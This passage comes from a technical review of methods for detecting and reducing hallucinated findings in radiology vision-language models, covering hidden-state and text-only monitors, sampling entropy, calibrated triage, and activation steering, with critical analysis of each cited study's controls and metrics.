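Token-probability monitors use the probabilities that the decoder assigned to each possible next token as it wrote. A common measure is the entropy:

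*H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)*

The entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and high when many tokens share it. But equally good wordings, such as "clear" and "unremarkable", also raise the entropy, so high entropy doesn't always indicate uncertainty about the film.

Hidden-state monitors need access to the model's internals. Most resemble the linear probes used to detect a pneumothorax, but they are trained to predict whether a statement is wrong.

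### ReXTrust

Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar (2024), in *ReXTrust*, introduced the first hidden-state monitor built for radiology reports. It works on drafts from MedVersa, a medical model whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, and has four steps:

1. Split the draft into single claims. A sentence that rules out pneumonia, pneumothorax and effusion becomes three findings.
2. Copy the hidden state at layer 16 for every token in a finding, compress each one to 1,024 numbers, and add a code for the token's place in the finding.
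3. Apply an attention step, so that the vector for "pneumothorax" can take account of the "no" before it.
4. Average the vectors and convert the result into a risk score between 0 and 1.

To train the monitor, Hardy and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each finding with the radiologist's report and label it a hallucination unless the report fully supported it. They trained the monitor on data from 231 MIMIC-CXR patients and tested it on data from 58 others.

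| Monitor | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | Hidden states | 0.875 |
| ReXTrust without attention | Hidden states | 0.868 |
| RadFlag | Repeated drafts | 0.800 |
| Entropy | Token probabilities | 0.736 |
| UniHD | Separate tools that check the image | 0.657 |
| CCP | Token probabilities, adjusted for wording | 0.654 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of repeated drafts | 0.603 |

EigenScore also uses hidden states but came last. It compares them across different drafts without learning from labelled errors, so ReXTrust's lead probably comes as much from its training on such errors as from its access to hidden states. Adding RadFlag's score to ReXTrust's raised the AUROC only to 0.882.

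The labels come from comparing the draft with the radiologist's report, so a correct finding that the radiologist left out counts as an error, as it does with GREEN. ReXTrust therefore learns to predict whether the radiologist's report would support a claim, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the film supports it. It also can't flag omissions, because a finding missing from the draft has no tokens to score.

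The test was also small. Its 424 studies came from 58 patients, about seven each, and findings from the same patient tend to be alike, so the result is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent findings.

ReXTrust's performance also varied by finding. Hardy and colleagues report a micro-averaged F1 for findings that contain a given word, counting only those with risk scores in the top or bottom quarter. The F1 was 0.91 for "pneumonia", 0.84 for "pleural effusion", 0.62 for "pneumothorax" and 0.58 for "tube". With two classes, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy, so ReXTrust was wrong about nearly four in ten of the pneumothorax findings counted, even though these had its most extreme scores.

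The rarity of errors may explain part of this. Suppose only 10 of 100 pneumothorax findings are wrong. A perfect ranking would place all 10 in the top quarter, along with 15 correct ones. If every finding in that quarter is flagged as wrong, even the perfect ranking is only 70% accurate.

### A retrained version for endoscopy

In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) retrained ReXTrust for five models that answered questions about images of the gut. Its AUROC ranged from 0.799 to 0.930, averaging 0.195 higher than the best alternative for each model. RadFlag's AUROC averaged 0.459, slightly worse than chance.

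ReXTrust clearly works on other models when retrained, but its lead over the other eight methods probably overstates the value of hidden states. It learned from up to 2,400 labelled answers per model, while the others had no such training. Each image also came with 12 structured questions, so the training and test questions were probably much alike. If a model usually gets one type of question wrong, a monitor can score well by recognising that type. Training a second monitor on only the text of the questions and answers would show how much this matters, but Lawal and colleagues don't report one. Their labels came from GREEN, which was designed for radiology reports.

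### A monitor that never receives the film

A text-only monitor performed as well as ReXTrust on chest reports. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (Thomas, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from mathematical reasoning, the process reward model, which scores each step of a text instead of the whole. Here each step is a sentence. The monitor is a small language model with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters. Its input is the Indication, Technique and Comparison sections and the draft so far, without the radiograph, and it estimates the probability that the latest sentence is correct.

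Thomas and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 sentences, most of them labelled examples of MAIRA-2's output. RadNLI, a text model, supplied the labels by checking whether any sentence in the radiologist's report implied the generated one. They also trained a version of ReXTrust on MAIRA-2's hidden states.

| Monitor | AUROC, MAIRA-2 drafts | AUROC, CheXagent drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model, 3 billion parameters | 0.841 | 0.754 |
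| Process reward model, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.834 | 0.729 |
| ReXTrust | 0.819 | 0.411 |
| Token statistics | 0.701 | Not reported |

The confidence intervals for ReXTrust and the process reward models overlap on MAIRA-2's drafts, so the two approaches are about equal there. This is a disappointing result for ReXTrust, because it reads MAIRA-2's hidden states, which contain information from the film, while the process reward models have no access to the film.

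Some kinds of sentence are more likely to be wrong than others, whatever the film shows. A comparison with an earlier film is often wrong, while "no pneumothorax" is usually right because most patients don't have one. On sentences that mention pneumothorax, the retrained ReXTrust had an F1 of 0.870 and the process reward models had 0.865 and 0.874, so the film evidently wasn't needed to reach those scores.

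ReXTrust may still use information from the radiograph even though its AUROC equals that of the process reward model, because two monitors can reach the same score in different ways. Combining them would help to settle the question, since a clear improvement over the process reward model alone would mean that the hidden states add information the text lacks.

Suppose two patients have the same Indication and the same draft, which says "no pneumothorax", but one of them has a pneumothorax. A text-only monitor must give both drafts the same score.

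The second column of the table shows a practical drawback of using hidden states. A direction that carries information about errors in MAIRA-2 need not carry the same information in CheXagent. ReXTrust flagged none of CheXagent's wrong sentences, though its accuracy was 80.5% because most of the sentences were correct. A hospital would need to retrain such a monitor whenever it changed models, and possibly after an update to the same model.

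Thomas and colleagues also used the process reward model to filter reports and choose between drafts. Discarding the 10% of reports with the lowest average scores raised the F1 on finding labels from 0.329 to 0.344. Generating 128 drafts per film and picking the one with the highest average score gave only 0.308. The F1 reached 0.357 when they grouped the drafts by reported findings and chose the group with the highest total score. Most of that gain may come from the number of drafts that agreed, since each additional draft raises a group's total.

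### The position of a word

Work on ordinary photographs gives another reason to doubt that internal signals reflect the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven ways of detecting objects that a model mentioned but that were not in the picture. Two used token probabilities and five used hidden states or attention. The study compared them with a deliberately crude baseline, the position of the word in the caption. Invented objects tend to come late, perhaps because models describe the obvious things first.

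Averaged over six models, AUROC was 0.797 for position alone, 0.805 for position divided by caption length, and 0.813 for the best internal method. Position divided by length beat every internal method on two older LLaVA models, but the best internal method led by about 3 to 8 points on InternVL2, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. Internal signals may therefore be more useful in newer models than the average suggests.

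Chen and colleagues then tested whether the internal methods also relied on a word's position in the caption. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they deleted the sentences before a word, which moved it towards the start of the caption, and the risk scores fell. As a comparison, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the word in roughly the same place. From the difference, they estimate that position accounted for 93% and 98% of the fall in the two methods based on attention, but only 20% in one based on the similarity between text and image.

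The two attention methods also performed almost as well when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey image and kept the caption. When a prompt asked for the smallest objects first, so that invented objects came earlier, both methods dropped to near chance.

All five internal methods predicted language-driven errors better than the two methods based on token probabilities. Chen and colleagues counted an error as language-driven if the model still produced the same word when given a blank image. On errors that depended on the image, the token-probability methods did about as well as the internal ones.

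None of the seven methods learned from labelled errors, so the results don't apply directly to ReXTrust. But a trained monitor could also rely on position, because hidden states reflect a token's position in the text. Position could predict errors even better in radiology reports, which often cover the anatomy in a customary order.

### The control a radiology monitor needs

A monitor for chest reports should at least beat a text-only monitor trained on the same labels and given each sentence's position. A more direct test is to keep the draft fixed and change the film. Researchers could run the model over "no pneumothorax" twice, once with a film that fits the sentence and once with one that shows a pneumothorax. The monitor's risk score should be higher for the second film. Across many pairs, a monitor that doesn't use the film would get the order right half the time. Both films should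 have a chest tube, or neither should, because otherwise the monitor could pass by detecting the tube.

Neither Hardy and colleagues nor Lawal and colleagues report a test of this kind. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) built similar pairs for monitors that check a statement against the patient's report and a cited reference text. A word-counting baseline that never received the report had an AUROC of 0.966, higher than every ready-made monitor and untrained language model in the comparison. It could not score above 0.5 on pairs that differed only in the report. Monitors trained on examples in which the report contradicted the statement ranked 90% to 93% of the pairs correctly.

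A monitor with no information about the patient can thus have a high AUROC. The monitors that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained can't check the first draft for a new film because they need a radiologist's report to compare it with.

### Mirage probes

Some researchers have tried to detect directly whether an answer used the image. Models can answer as though they had an image when there is none, and *Mirage Probes* looks for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present. The researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled a response a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and a non-mirage if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. They left out the cases in between.

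They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, and kept pairs in which one version produced a mirage and another did not. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, linear probes on the residual stream were right 75.0% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that used only the words of the response reached 61.9% and 59.1%, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information that the words do not.

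The headline accuracies of 97.4% and 96.0% are higher, but they come from a probe on the difference between the hidden states with and without the image. This probe has a large advantage because the labels come from comparing the same two runs. Anyone who has run the model twice can compare the answers directly, without a probe.

The labels are only a rough guide. A model that correctly reads a normal film will report no effusion, and a model answering without the film may well report the same. The matching answers would be labelled a mirage even though the first one came from the image.

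### Asking the same question fifteen times

Hospitals that use commercial models can't read hidden states at all, so they have to rely on other signals. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each question 15 times. The same model then grouped answers that meant the same thing, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups:

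*DSE = −Σ p_i log₁₀ p_i*

Here *p_i* is the share of answers in group *i*. The entropy is 0 if all 15 answers agree and 1.18 if they all differ. The researchers rejected every question with an entropy above 0.3.

GPT-4o correctly answered 51.7% of 706 questions about X-rays, scans and other images, and 76.3% of the 334 questions that remained after filtering. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to about 68%, based on the results for the separate datasets, although the abstract gives 63.8%.

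Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from discarding a hard type of question. In the larger dataset, filtering raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 79.0%, but the filter kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan and only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal. If accuracy within each type had stayed the same, this change in the mix would have raised overall accuracy to 72.6%, accounting for about two thirds of the gain. GPT-4o correctly answered four of the 11 remaining abnormality questions.

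The threshold also needs adjusting for yes/no questions. With only two possible answers, the entropy can't exceed log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. A threshold of 0.3 would reject only a split of eight to seven, since even nine to six gives 0.292. Wienholt and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold for each model and use. They put the cost at about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, most of it for comparing the answers with one another.

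### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are right. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed every pneumothorax in Kale and Bajwa's test, its average probability of "Yes" on the positive films was 2.6%. On a film with exactly that probability, all 15 samples would say "No" about two thirds of the time:

*0.974¹⁵ = 0.67*

If a model missed a pneumothorax in every sampled answer, the entropy across samples would be zero, and a monitor based on that entropy would classify the answer as reliable. Taking more samples wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of a distribution concentrated on the wrong answer. Monitors based on token probabilities have the same problem, since the model assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong token.

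Lawal and colleagues measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer in endoscopy. Across the five models, 8.9% of wrong answers had at least 80% agreement between samples. For Lingshu-32B, the figure was 20.4%. In one example, Lingshu answered "Colon" eight times out of ten for an image of the caecum, and a consistency check rated the answer as safe. The caecum is the pouch where the large bowel begins, so the answer is more imprecise than invented, but the check would also have rated a dangerous mistake as safe if the model had repeated it as often.

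Consistent errors can't be the only reason sampling did so badly in that study, because more than 90% of the wrong answers were less consistent than this. Lingshu's answers were also mostly three words or fewer, which may be too little text for the software that compares them.

A hidden-state monitor could catch a confident error only if the hidden state differs from that of a confident correct answer. Text-only experiments by Cheang and colleagues suggest that this difference can be small when the error comes from a learned association.

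### A second opinion on the film

Another approach is to compare the report with evidence from a separate model, which may not make the same mistakes. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, November 2026) introduced a checker called Rad-Linter. An ordinary image classifier scores the film for nine findings, then a language model with 1.5 billion parameters compares these scores with the report and flags disagreements. Unlike ReXTrust and the process reward model, Rad-Linter can flag omissions, such as when the classifier gives effusion a high score but the report doesn't mention it.

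Cheng and colleagues designed their test so that a checker would need both the report and the scores. They paired two real reports, one that mentions atelectasis as present and one that does not, with two sets of scores from other patients, one high and one low for atelectasis. Of the four combinations, two are consistent and two are not. A checker that uses only the report, or only the scores, gets exactly half right.

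Rad-Linter classified 98.5% of the 524 combinations correctly, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules. It did better because it could interpret wording such as "possible effusion". When the score was high but the report denied or omitted the finding, the rules did just as well (98.2% against 97.4%). A hospital that mainly wants to catch missed findings might therefore need only the classifier and some simple rules.

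The 98.5% figure measures how well Rad-Linter compares a report with a list of scores, not how well it finds mistakes in real reports. The reports and scores came from different patients, software supplied the correct answers, and no clinician confirmed an error. None of the test cases concerned pneumothorax, and about three quarters concerned cardiomegaly or atelectasis. In practice, Rad-Linter can only flag an error when the image classifier disagrees with the report, so it would not flag a small pneumothorax that both had missed.

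### How many alarms to expect

Even a monitor with a good AUROC raises many false alarms when most findings are correct. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 findings, of which 100 are wrong, and that a hospital sets the threshold to catch 80 of those errors. These numbers are invented. The false alarms can be estimated with the same normal model that gave the best accuracy for a probe:

*false alarm rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) − d)*, where *d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)*

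| AUROC | Monitor with this score | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | ReXTrust | 80 | about 195 | 29% |
| 0.800 | RadFlag | 80 | about 325 | 20% |
| 0.736 | Entropy | 80 | about 430 | 16% |

With eight findings per report, the best of these monitors would raise about two alarms per report, most of them false. It would also miss 20 of the 100 wrong findings, and the lack of an alarm might reassure the reader about them. Catching 95 of the 100 would produce about 455 false alarms.

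As the model improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 findings were wrong, the same monitor at the same threshold would raise 16 true alarms and about 210 false ones, so only 7% would be true. A radiologist who saw this many false alarms would probably start to ignore the monitor.

Flagging could still save time if the hospital used the scores to decide which answers to check first. Deciding when to accept an answer without any check is harder.

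### Accepting answers without review

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, first released in June 2026) uses calibrated triage, which accepts an answer only if its confidence score is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The threshold must come with a statistical guarantee that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit. A hospital obtains this guarantee by testing candidate thresholds on its own labelled cases.

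Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested nine confidence measures on five general open models and three sets of medical questions. Measures trained on everyday images transferred poorly to medical ones, so a hospital that uses a measure trained elsewhere still needs local labels.

Suppose a hospital fixes one threshold in advance and wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. It needs at least 59 labelled answers above the threshold, all of them correct. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* accepted answers would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at *n* = 59. For a limit of 1%, the hospital needs at least 299.

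Such a guarantee applies to the average across all questions in the sample, so a model could meet it and still miss every pneumothorax. To show that the system accepts a false "No" on fewer than 5% of films with a pneumothorax, the hospital would need to test it on 59 such films without a failure. If 5% of its films show a pneumothorax, it would have to label about 1,180 films to find that many.

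## Correcting outputs by editing hidden states

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. It might improve a doubtful sentence that a monitor could only flag. But it might also just make the model output "Yes" more often, which can raise a score without making the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

### Two kinds of edit

The simpler kind uses a contrast vector. Researchers collect hidden states at one layer for positive examples, such as statements that a patient has pneumonia, and for negative ones. They subtract one average from the other and add the result to the hidden state of each new case:

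*v = mean state on positive examples − mean state on negative examples*

*h′ = h + αv*

The strength α sets how hard the edit pushes, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

The method adds the same vector to the hidden state for every film, which limits what it can do. The Yes/No margin is *u·h*, where *h* is the final hidden state, so adding *αv* to *h* would change every margin by the same amount, *α(u·v)*. This would be equivalent to moving the threshold, and the films would stay in the same order. An edit at an earlier layer can change their order, because the later layers respond differently to different films, but part of its effect may still be the same shift for every film.

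The other kind of edit works on sparse autoencoder features. The SAE rewrites *h* as a list of feature strengths *z*, and the researcher changes some of them to get *z′*. Replacing the hidden state with one rebuilt from *z′* would also bring in the SAE's reconstruction error. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore add back only the difference that the edit makes:

*h′ = h + α(decode(z′) − decode(z))*

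The reconstruction error and the unedited features cancel. Setting feature *j* to zero subtracts *αz_j d_j*, where *d_j* is the feature's direction, and doubling the feature adds the same amount. With α = 0.2, zeroing a feature removes only a fifth of its contribution. The edit has no effect where the feature is inactive, whereas a contrast vector changes the hidden states for every film.

### Features chosen by the errors they cause

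A feature's name is a poor guide to what steering with it will do: in the MAIRA-2 trial, features rarely changed only the concept they were named for. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ignored names and measured each feature's effect on GREEN errors. For RadVLM, the procedure had four steps:

1. Train SAEs with 32,768 features each on hidden states from 3,000 training studies.
2. Rank validation reports by their number of GREEN errors. At each of four layers, keep the roughly 500 features whose average activation differs most between the worst and best quarters.
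3. Set one feature to zero, generate reports for 100 validation films, and count the change in false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities.
4. Suppress the features whose removal reduced errors, and double those whose removal increased them.

One feature can affect two error types in opposite ways. Removing feature 2541 at layer 16 reduced missing findings by nine per 100 reports but increased false findings by 14. The researchers therefore ranked features separately for each error type before merging the lists, and suppressed any feature that appeared on both the suppress and boost lists.

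The screen is noisy. It produces about 8,000 estimates (500 features, four layers and four error types), each from only 100 films, so some of the largest effects will be due to chance. The result for feature 15810 looks suspicious. The feature was clearly active in only 43 of 9,951 validation studies, yet removing it seemed to add 30 false findings per 100 reports. It fires on repeated phrases, so a few reports may have fallen into long repetitions, or its weaker activations may matter more than they appear to.

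The researchers tuned the strength and the number of features on 200 validation films, then tested each model on 3,314 MIMIC-CXR films. The composite score is 40% GREEN, 30% RadGraph F1, 20% CheXbert F1 and 10% BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | GREEN, before | GREEN, after | Composite, before | Composite, after | Relative gain in composite |
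|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 | 31.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 22.3 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 17.0% |

In absolute terms, GREEN rose by one to three points, and all three models still scored below 32. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call the gains moderate and don't offer the method as a replacement for fine-tuning. The 17.0% gain reported for CheXOne may be too high. Applying the stated weights to its four scores gives a composite of 26.6 before steering, rather than the reported 25.0, and a gain of about 10%.

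### More findings, true and false

The error counts for RadVLM show what the higher score consists of.

| Error type | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |

Steering made the reports more complete but added about two errors for every missing finding it recovered. GREEN still rose because it divides the number of matching findings by the total of matching findings and errors. For example, a draft with two matching findings and five errors, one of which is a missing finding, scores 2/7, or 0.29, close to RadVLM's average. If steering recovers the missing finding but invents three others, the score rises to 3/10, or 0.30, although the number of errors has grown from five to seven. In general, a recovered finding raises the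 score as long as fewer than 1/GREEN new errors come with it, so a model with a lower score can invent more findings for each one it recovers and still improve its score.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the extra false findings to more thorough reporting with some repeated template text, not to dangerous fabrication. Some may be real findings that the radiologist left out, but nobody checked them against the films. In at least one case, the steered model fabricated findings. The unsteered model correctly described a catheter on an otherwise normal film, but the steered model added an effusion and atelectasis, which cut the GREEN score from 1.00 to 0.20.

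The study also used GREEN to select the features, help set the steering strength and score the result. Testing on new films guards against features that suit only the validation films, but not against features that exploit a quirk of GREEN. RadGraph F1 rose for all three models, which is some reassurance, but like GREEN it compares the draft with the radiologist's report. CheXbert F1 rose for two models and fell slightly for LLaVA-Rad. A stronger check would be for radiologists to read steered and unsteered drafts beside the film, without knowing which drafts were steered.

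The best evidence for editing hidden states comes from IU-Xray, a collection from Indiana. The researchers ran RadVLM on 3,307 of its films with the same features and settings. GREEN rose from 49.7 to 53.6, but CheXbert F1 dropped from 49.2 to 47.0. Missing findings fell by 850 while false findings rose by 223, a much better trade-off than on MIMIC-CXR, and total errors fell.

The researchers also compared the three models' features. They report that the features worth boosting overlap by 65% to 75% between models, and those worth suppressing by only 41% to 58%. They interpret this to mean that the models share good reporting habits, such as working through the anatomy in order, but that each has its own stock phrases that lead to errors. Features in different models have no common numbering, so the percentages compare only how each model's features divide among the four error types. Two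 models could overlap by 75% without sharing a single concept. Still, anyone who changes models should expect to redo the list of features to suppress.

### The pneumonia test

Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, tested whether steering improves diagnosis or only moves the decision threshold. They asked MedGemma 1.5 (4 billion parameters), CheXOne and Nvidia's NV-Reason-CXR-3B whether each of 624 children's films showed pneumonia. Of these films, 390 showed pneumonia and 234 were normal.

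They built three contrast vectors for each model:

- The text vector contrasts 30 statements that pneumonia is present with 30 that it is absent.
- The film vector contrasts 30 films showing pneumonia with 30 normal ones, with the same question each time.
- The answer vector contrasts 30 affirmative phrases with 30 negative ones and has nothing to do with pneumonia.

They chose each vector's layer and strength by F1 score on 100 development films. They fitted a separate threshold for every condition, including the unsteered models, on another 100 films. The table gives F1 on the test films.

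| Vector | MedGemma, default threshold | MedGemma, fitted threshold | NV-Reason, fitted threshold | CheXOne, fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.891 | 0.769 | 0.853 |
| Text | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.867 |
| Film | 0.859 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.852 |
| Answer | 0.873 | 0.887 | 0.798 | 0.807 |

The MedGemma columns show how reporting steering results at a single threshold can mislead. The text vector raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.868, but this doesn't show that the model read films better, because the answer vector, which only favours "Yes", scored slightly higher. Fitting a threshold without any steering gave 0.891, and no vector reliably beat that. MedGemma already ranked the films well, but its threshold for "Yes" was too high, a failure called miscalibration. The one-word prompt that Kale and Bajwa gave HuatuoGPT-Vision acted much like the answer vector, raising both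 recall and false alarms.

Only NV-Reason kept a clear gain from the pneumonia vectors after calibration. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.039 to 0.119 with the text vector and 0.063 to 0.124 with the film vector. Farina and colleagues are cautious about this result because the unsteered model gave almost no probability to either "Yes" or "No" as its first word. Steering raised their combined probability to 5% with the text vector and 25% with the film vector. Part of the gain may therefore come from pushing the model towards the expected form of answer, which a better prompt might also do.

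There is a further reason for doubt. A program that called every one of these films pneumonia would have an F1 of:

*2 × 390 / (2 × 390 + 234) = 0.769*

This is exactly NV-Reason's score without steering, so its fitted threshold probably called every film positive. If so, steering beat a useless threshold but may not have improved on the best the unsteered model could do. Comparing the AUROC with and without steering would show whether it did. NV-Reason's best steered result, 0.873, is still below MedGemma's result without steering.

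The test set was also small, came from one collection, and covered only children. Nearly two thirds of the films showed pneumonia, and all the rest were normal. The results provide little evidence about adults, or about the harder task of telling pneumonia from atelectasis.

### Random vectors and blank films

Farina and colleagues also steered each model with 20 random vectors at the same layer and strength as the pneumonia vector. Random vectors have no connection with pneumonia, but a strong enough push in any direction disturbs the later layers and can move many answers across the threshold. If random vectors raise F1 as much as the pneumonia vector does, the gain is not evidence that the pneumonia vector represents pneumonia.

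For CheXOne, all three chosen vectors performed within or near the range of random vectors at the default threshold. MedGemma's text vector clearly outperformed the random vectors but gave no gain after calibration. A vector can have a specific effect on a model's scores without improving its diagnoses, so steering studies need both random-vector and calibration controls.

Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) found in *Modalens* that random vectors could change many of MedGemma-27B's answers. At the best layer for MIMIC-CXR, steering vectors changed 41.2% of answers, compared with at most 19.8% for random vectors of the same size. But on VQA-RAD, with only 20 cases, random vectors changed 70% of answers and steering vectors changed 60%. These figures include all changed answers, not only corrections.

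Another control is to repeat the steering without the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object in a picture was above or below another. A probe read the answer from the hidden states with 94% accuracy, while the model itself was right only 59% of the time. Amplifying the relevant direction in the hidden states raised the model's accuracy to 79%. The same edit raised accuracy by 19 points when the researchers replaced the picture with a grey rectangle, compared with 21 points with the picture. The edit had strengthened the model's tendency to guess "above" rather than bringing out hidden knowledge of the picture.

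That experiment used ordinary pictures, but the control is easy to apply to chest films. If a pneumothorax vector raises F1 as much with blank films as with real ones, the gain does not come from what the films show.

Steering can also fall short even when the hidden states clearly encode the answer. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on the text-only Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model identified only 45.1% of the hazardous cases in its own answers. Steering closed only part of that gap.

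### Removing invented comparisons

Steering looks like a good way to reduce comparisons with films the model never saw, because these comparisons are partly a matter of wording. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for them from pairs of reports on the same film, one with comparisons and one without (*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*).

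Simply averaging the differences between original and cleaned reports could mix clinical content with style. If a report calls an effusion "unchanged", the difference between it and its cleaned version may also carry information about effusions, and steering the model against it could remove the finding along with the comparison. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model sort the findings into classes such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged". They took the main direction of difference in each class, made these directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them. The clinical content should vary between classes and cancel out, leaving the shared style.

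The perpendicular step doesn't fit this reasoning well. It subtracts from each direction whatever that direction shares with the earlier ones, so it removes part of the shared style that the average is meant to keep. It also makes the directions perpendicular to one another rather than to the clinical findings, so readers can tell only from the results whether the vector spares those findings.

On MIMIC-CXR, the method worked best with BiomedGPT, a general biomedical model. The researchers steered the outputs of its attention steps while it wrote the Impression section. A classifier's average score for mentions of earlier films fell from 0.237 to 0.189, and the number of sentences with comparison words fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, so most of the invented comparisons remained. Random vectors did not have this effect, which suggests that the effect is specific to the chosen direction.

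Li and colleagues also report that the average F1 over 14 findings rose from 0.224 to 0.321, and conclude that steering both removes hallucinations and improves accuracy. But with a variant of the method at strength zero, F1 was already 0.295, even though both measures of comparisons were identical to the baseline, as they should be. Most of the apparent gain in accuracy therefore occurred without steering, which suggests a difference in how the researchers ran or scored the baseline.

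Their examples also show lost or altered findings. In one, the original draft described effusions, oedema, severe cardiomegaly and pacemaker leads, and said there was no pneumothorax. The steered draft kept only the oedema and effusions. In another, steering changed the reported position of a catheter tip from the superior vena cava, the large vein above the heart, to a vein further from the heart. Both drafts described the same film, so at least one position was wrong. The edits that Li and colleagues call surgical removed or changed much more than the comparisons in these drafts.

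The method did not work in the other models tested. In a smaller report-writing model with a two-layer decoder, the classifier's score rose slightly, and in LLaVA-Med nothing changed. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-Med's design, which places image tokens before the text as most current models do, makes steering harder. But LLaVA-Med had no comparison words to remove, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of its design.

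Another approach is to delete comparisons from the training reports and retrain. Li and colleagues object that the retrained model can't describe change even when it receives an earlier film, whereas a hospital can switch steering off for patients who have one. The objection is fair for this kind of retraining, but it doesn't apply to MAIRA-2's approach, which supplies the model with the earlier film and report. A simple rule in the hospital's software could also flag words such as "unchanged" whenever the software did not send an earlier film.

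### Editing token probabilities instead

Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *VGS-Decoding*, leave the hidden states alone and change the probabilities of the next token. At each step, the model runs once with the film and once with a noisy copy. If a word depends on the film, noise should make it less probable. If it comes from habit, its probability should stay the same or rise. The visual grounding score (VGS) compares the word's probability with the original film, *p*, and with the noisy one, *q*:

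*VGS = (p − q) / (p + q)*

*new probability ∝ p × max(1 + α·VGS, 0.01)*

Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.5 and "right" 0.4, and that noise changes these to 0.6 and 0.1. With α = 1, "left" gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.45 and "right" gets 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, so the model now writes "right".

Kolli and colleagues tested the method on VQA-RAD and on 13,121 questions about MIMIC-CXR films. The overall score combines accuracy on closed questions with the share of expected words that appear in open answers.

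| Model | Gain on VQA-RAD | Gain on MIMIC-CXR questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | +4.1 points | +4.5 points |
| CheXagent | +0.9 points | +0.1 points |
| MedGemma | +8.2 points | +9.1 points |

Three earlier methods for reducing hallucinations, none designed for medicine, often made these models worse. VGS-Decoding takes about twice as long as ordinary decoding.

The score rewards dependence on the film, even when the output is wrong. If a model wrongly writes "pneumothorax" because the film shows a chest drain, noise that obscures the drain will lower the word's probability, and the method will strengthen the error.

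The method also can't correct a confident miss. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave "Yes" an average probability of 2.6% on films with a pneumothorax. With α = 1, the method can at most double a token's weight. "No" would keep nearly all of its weight, so "Yes" would rise to only about 5%.

Some of the gain on yes/no questions may come from another threshold shift. When Kale and Bajwa replaced the films with a plain grey image, every model they tested answered "No". If mild noise also pushes models towards "No", though more weakly, VGS-Decoding will favour "Yes" whatever the film shows. Recall and specificity for each finding would show whether this happens, but Kolli and colleagues report accuracy instead.

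### Steering, thresholds and retraining

For yes/no questions, changing the decision threshold is the natural first choice. It requires token probabilities and some labelled films, and its effects are easy to predict because it can't change how the model ranks cases. For MedGemma, it worked as well as any steering vector. Steering is worth considering only if it improves the ranking, which AUROC can measure without choosing a threshold.

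The case for steering is stronger for reports, because a report has no single threshold to adjust. A better prompt is still easier to try. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Steering Vector* that simple prompting has often beaten steering in large tests on text-only models, although their own, more flexible method did better than prompting.

Retraining can add information that the hidden states lack, which neither steering nor a new threshold can do. MedScope-4B, for instance, began to find pneumothoraces only after Gurram and colleagues added more films showing them to its training data. But retraining does not always work. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only Lingshu finds pneumothoraces.

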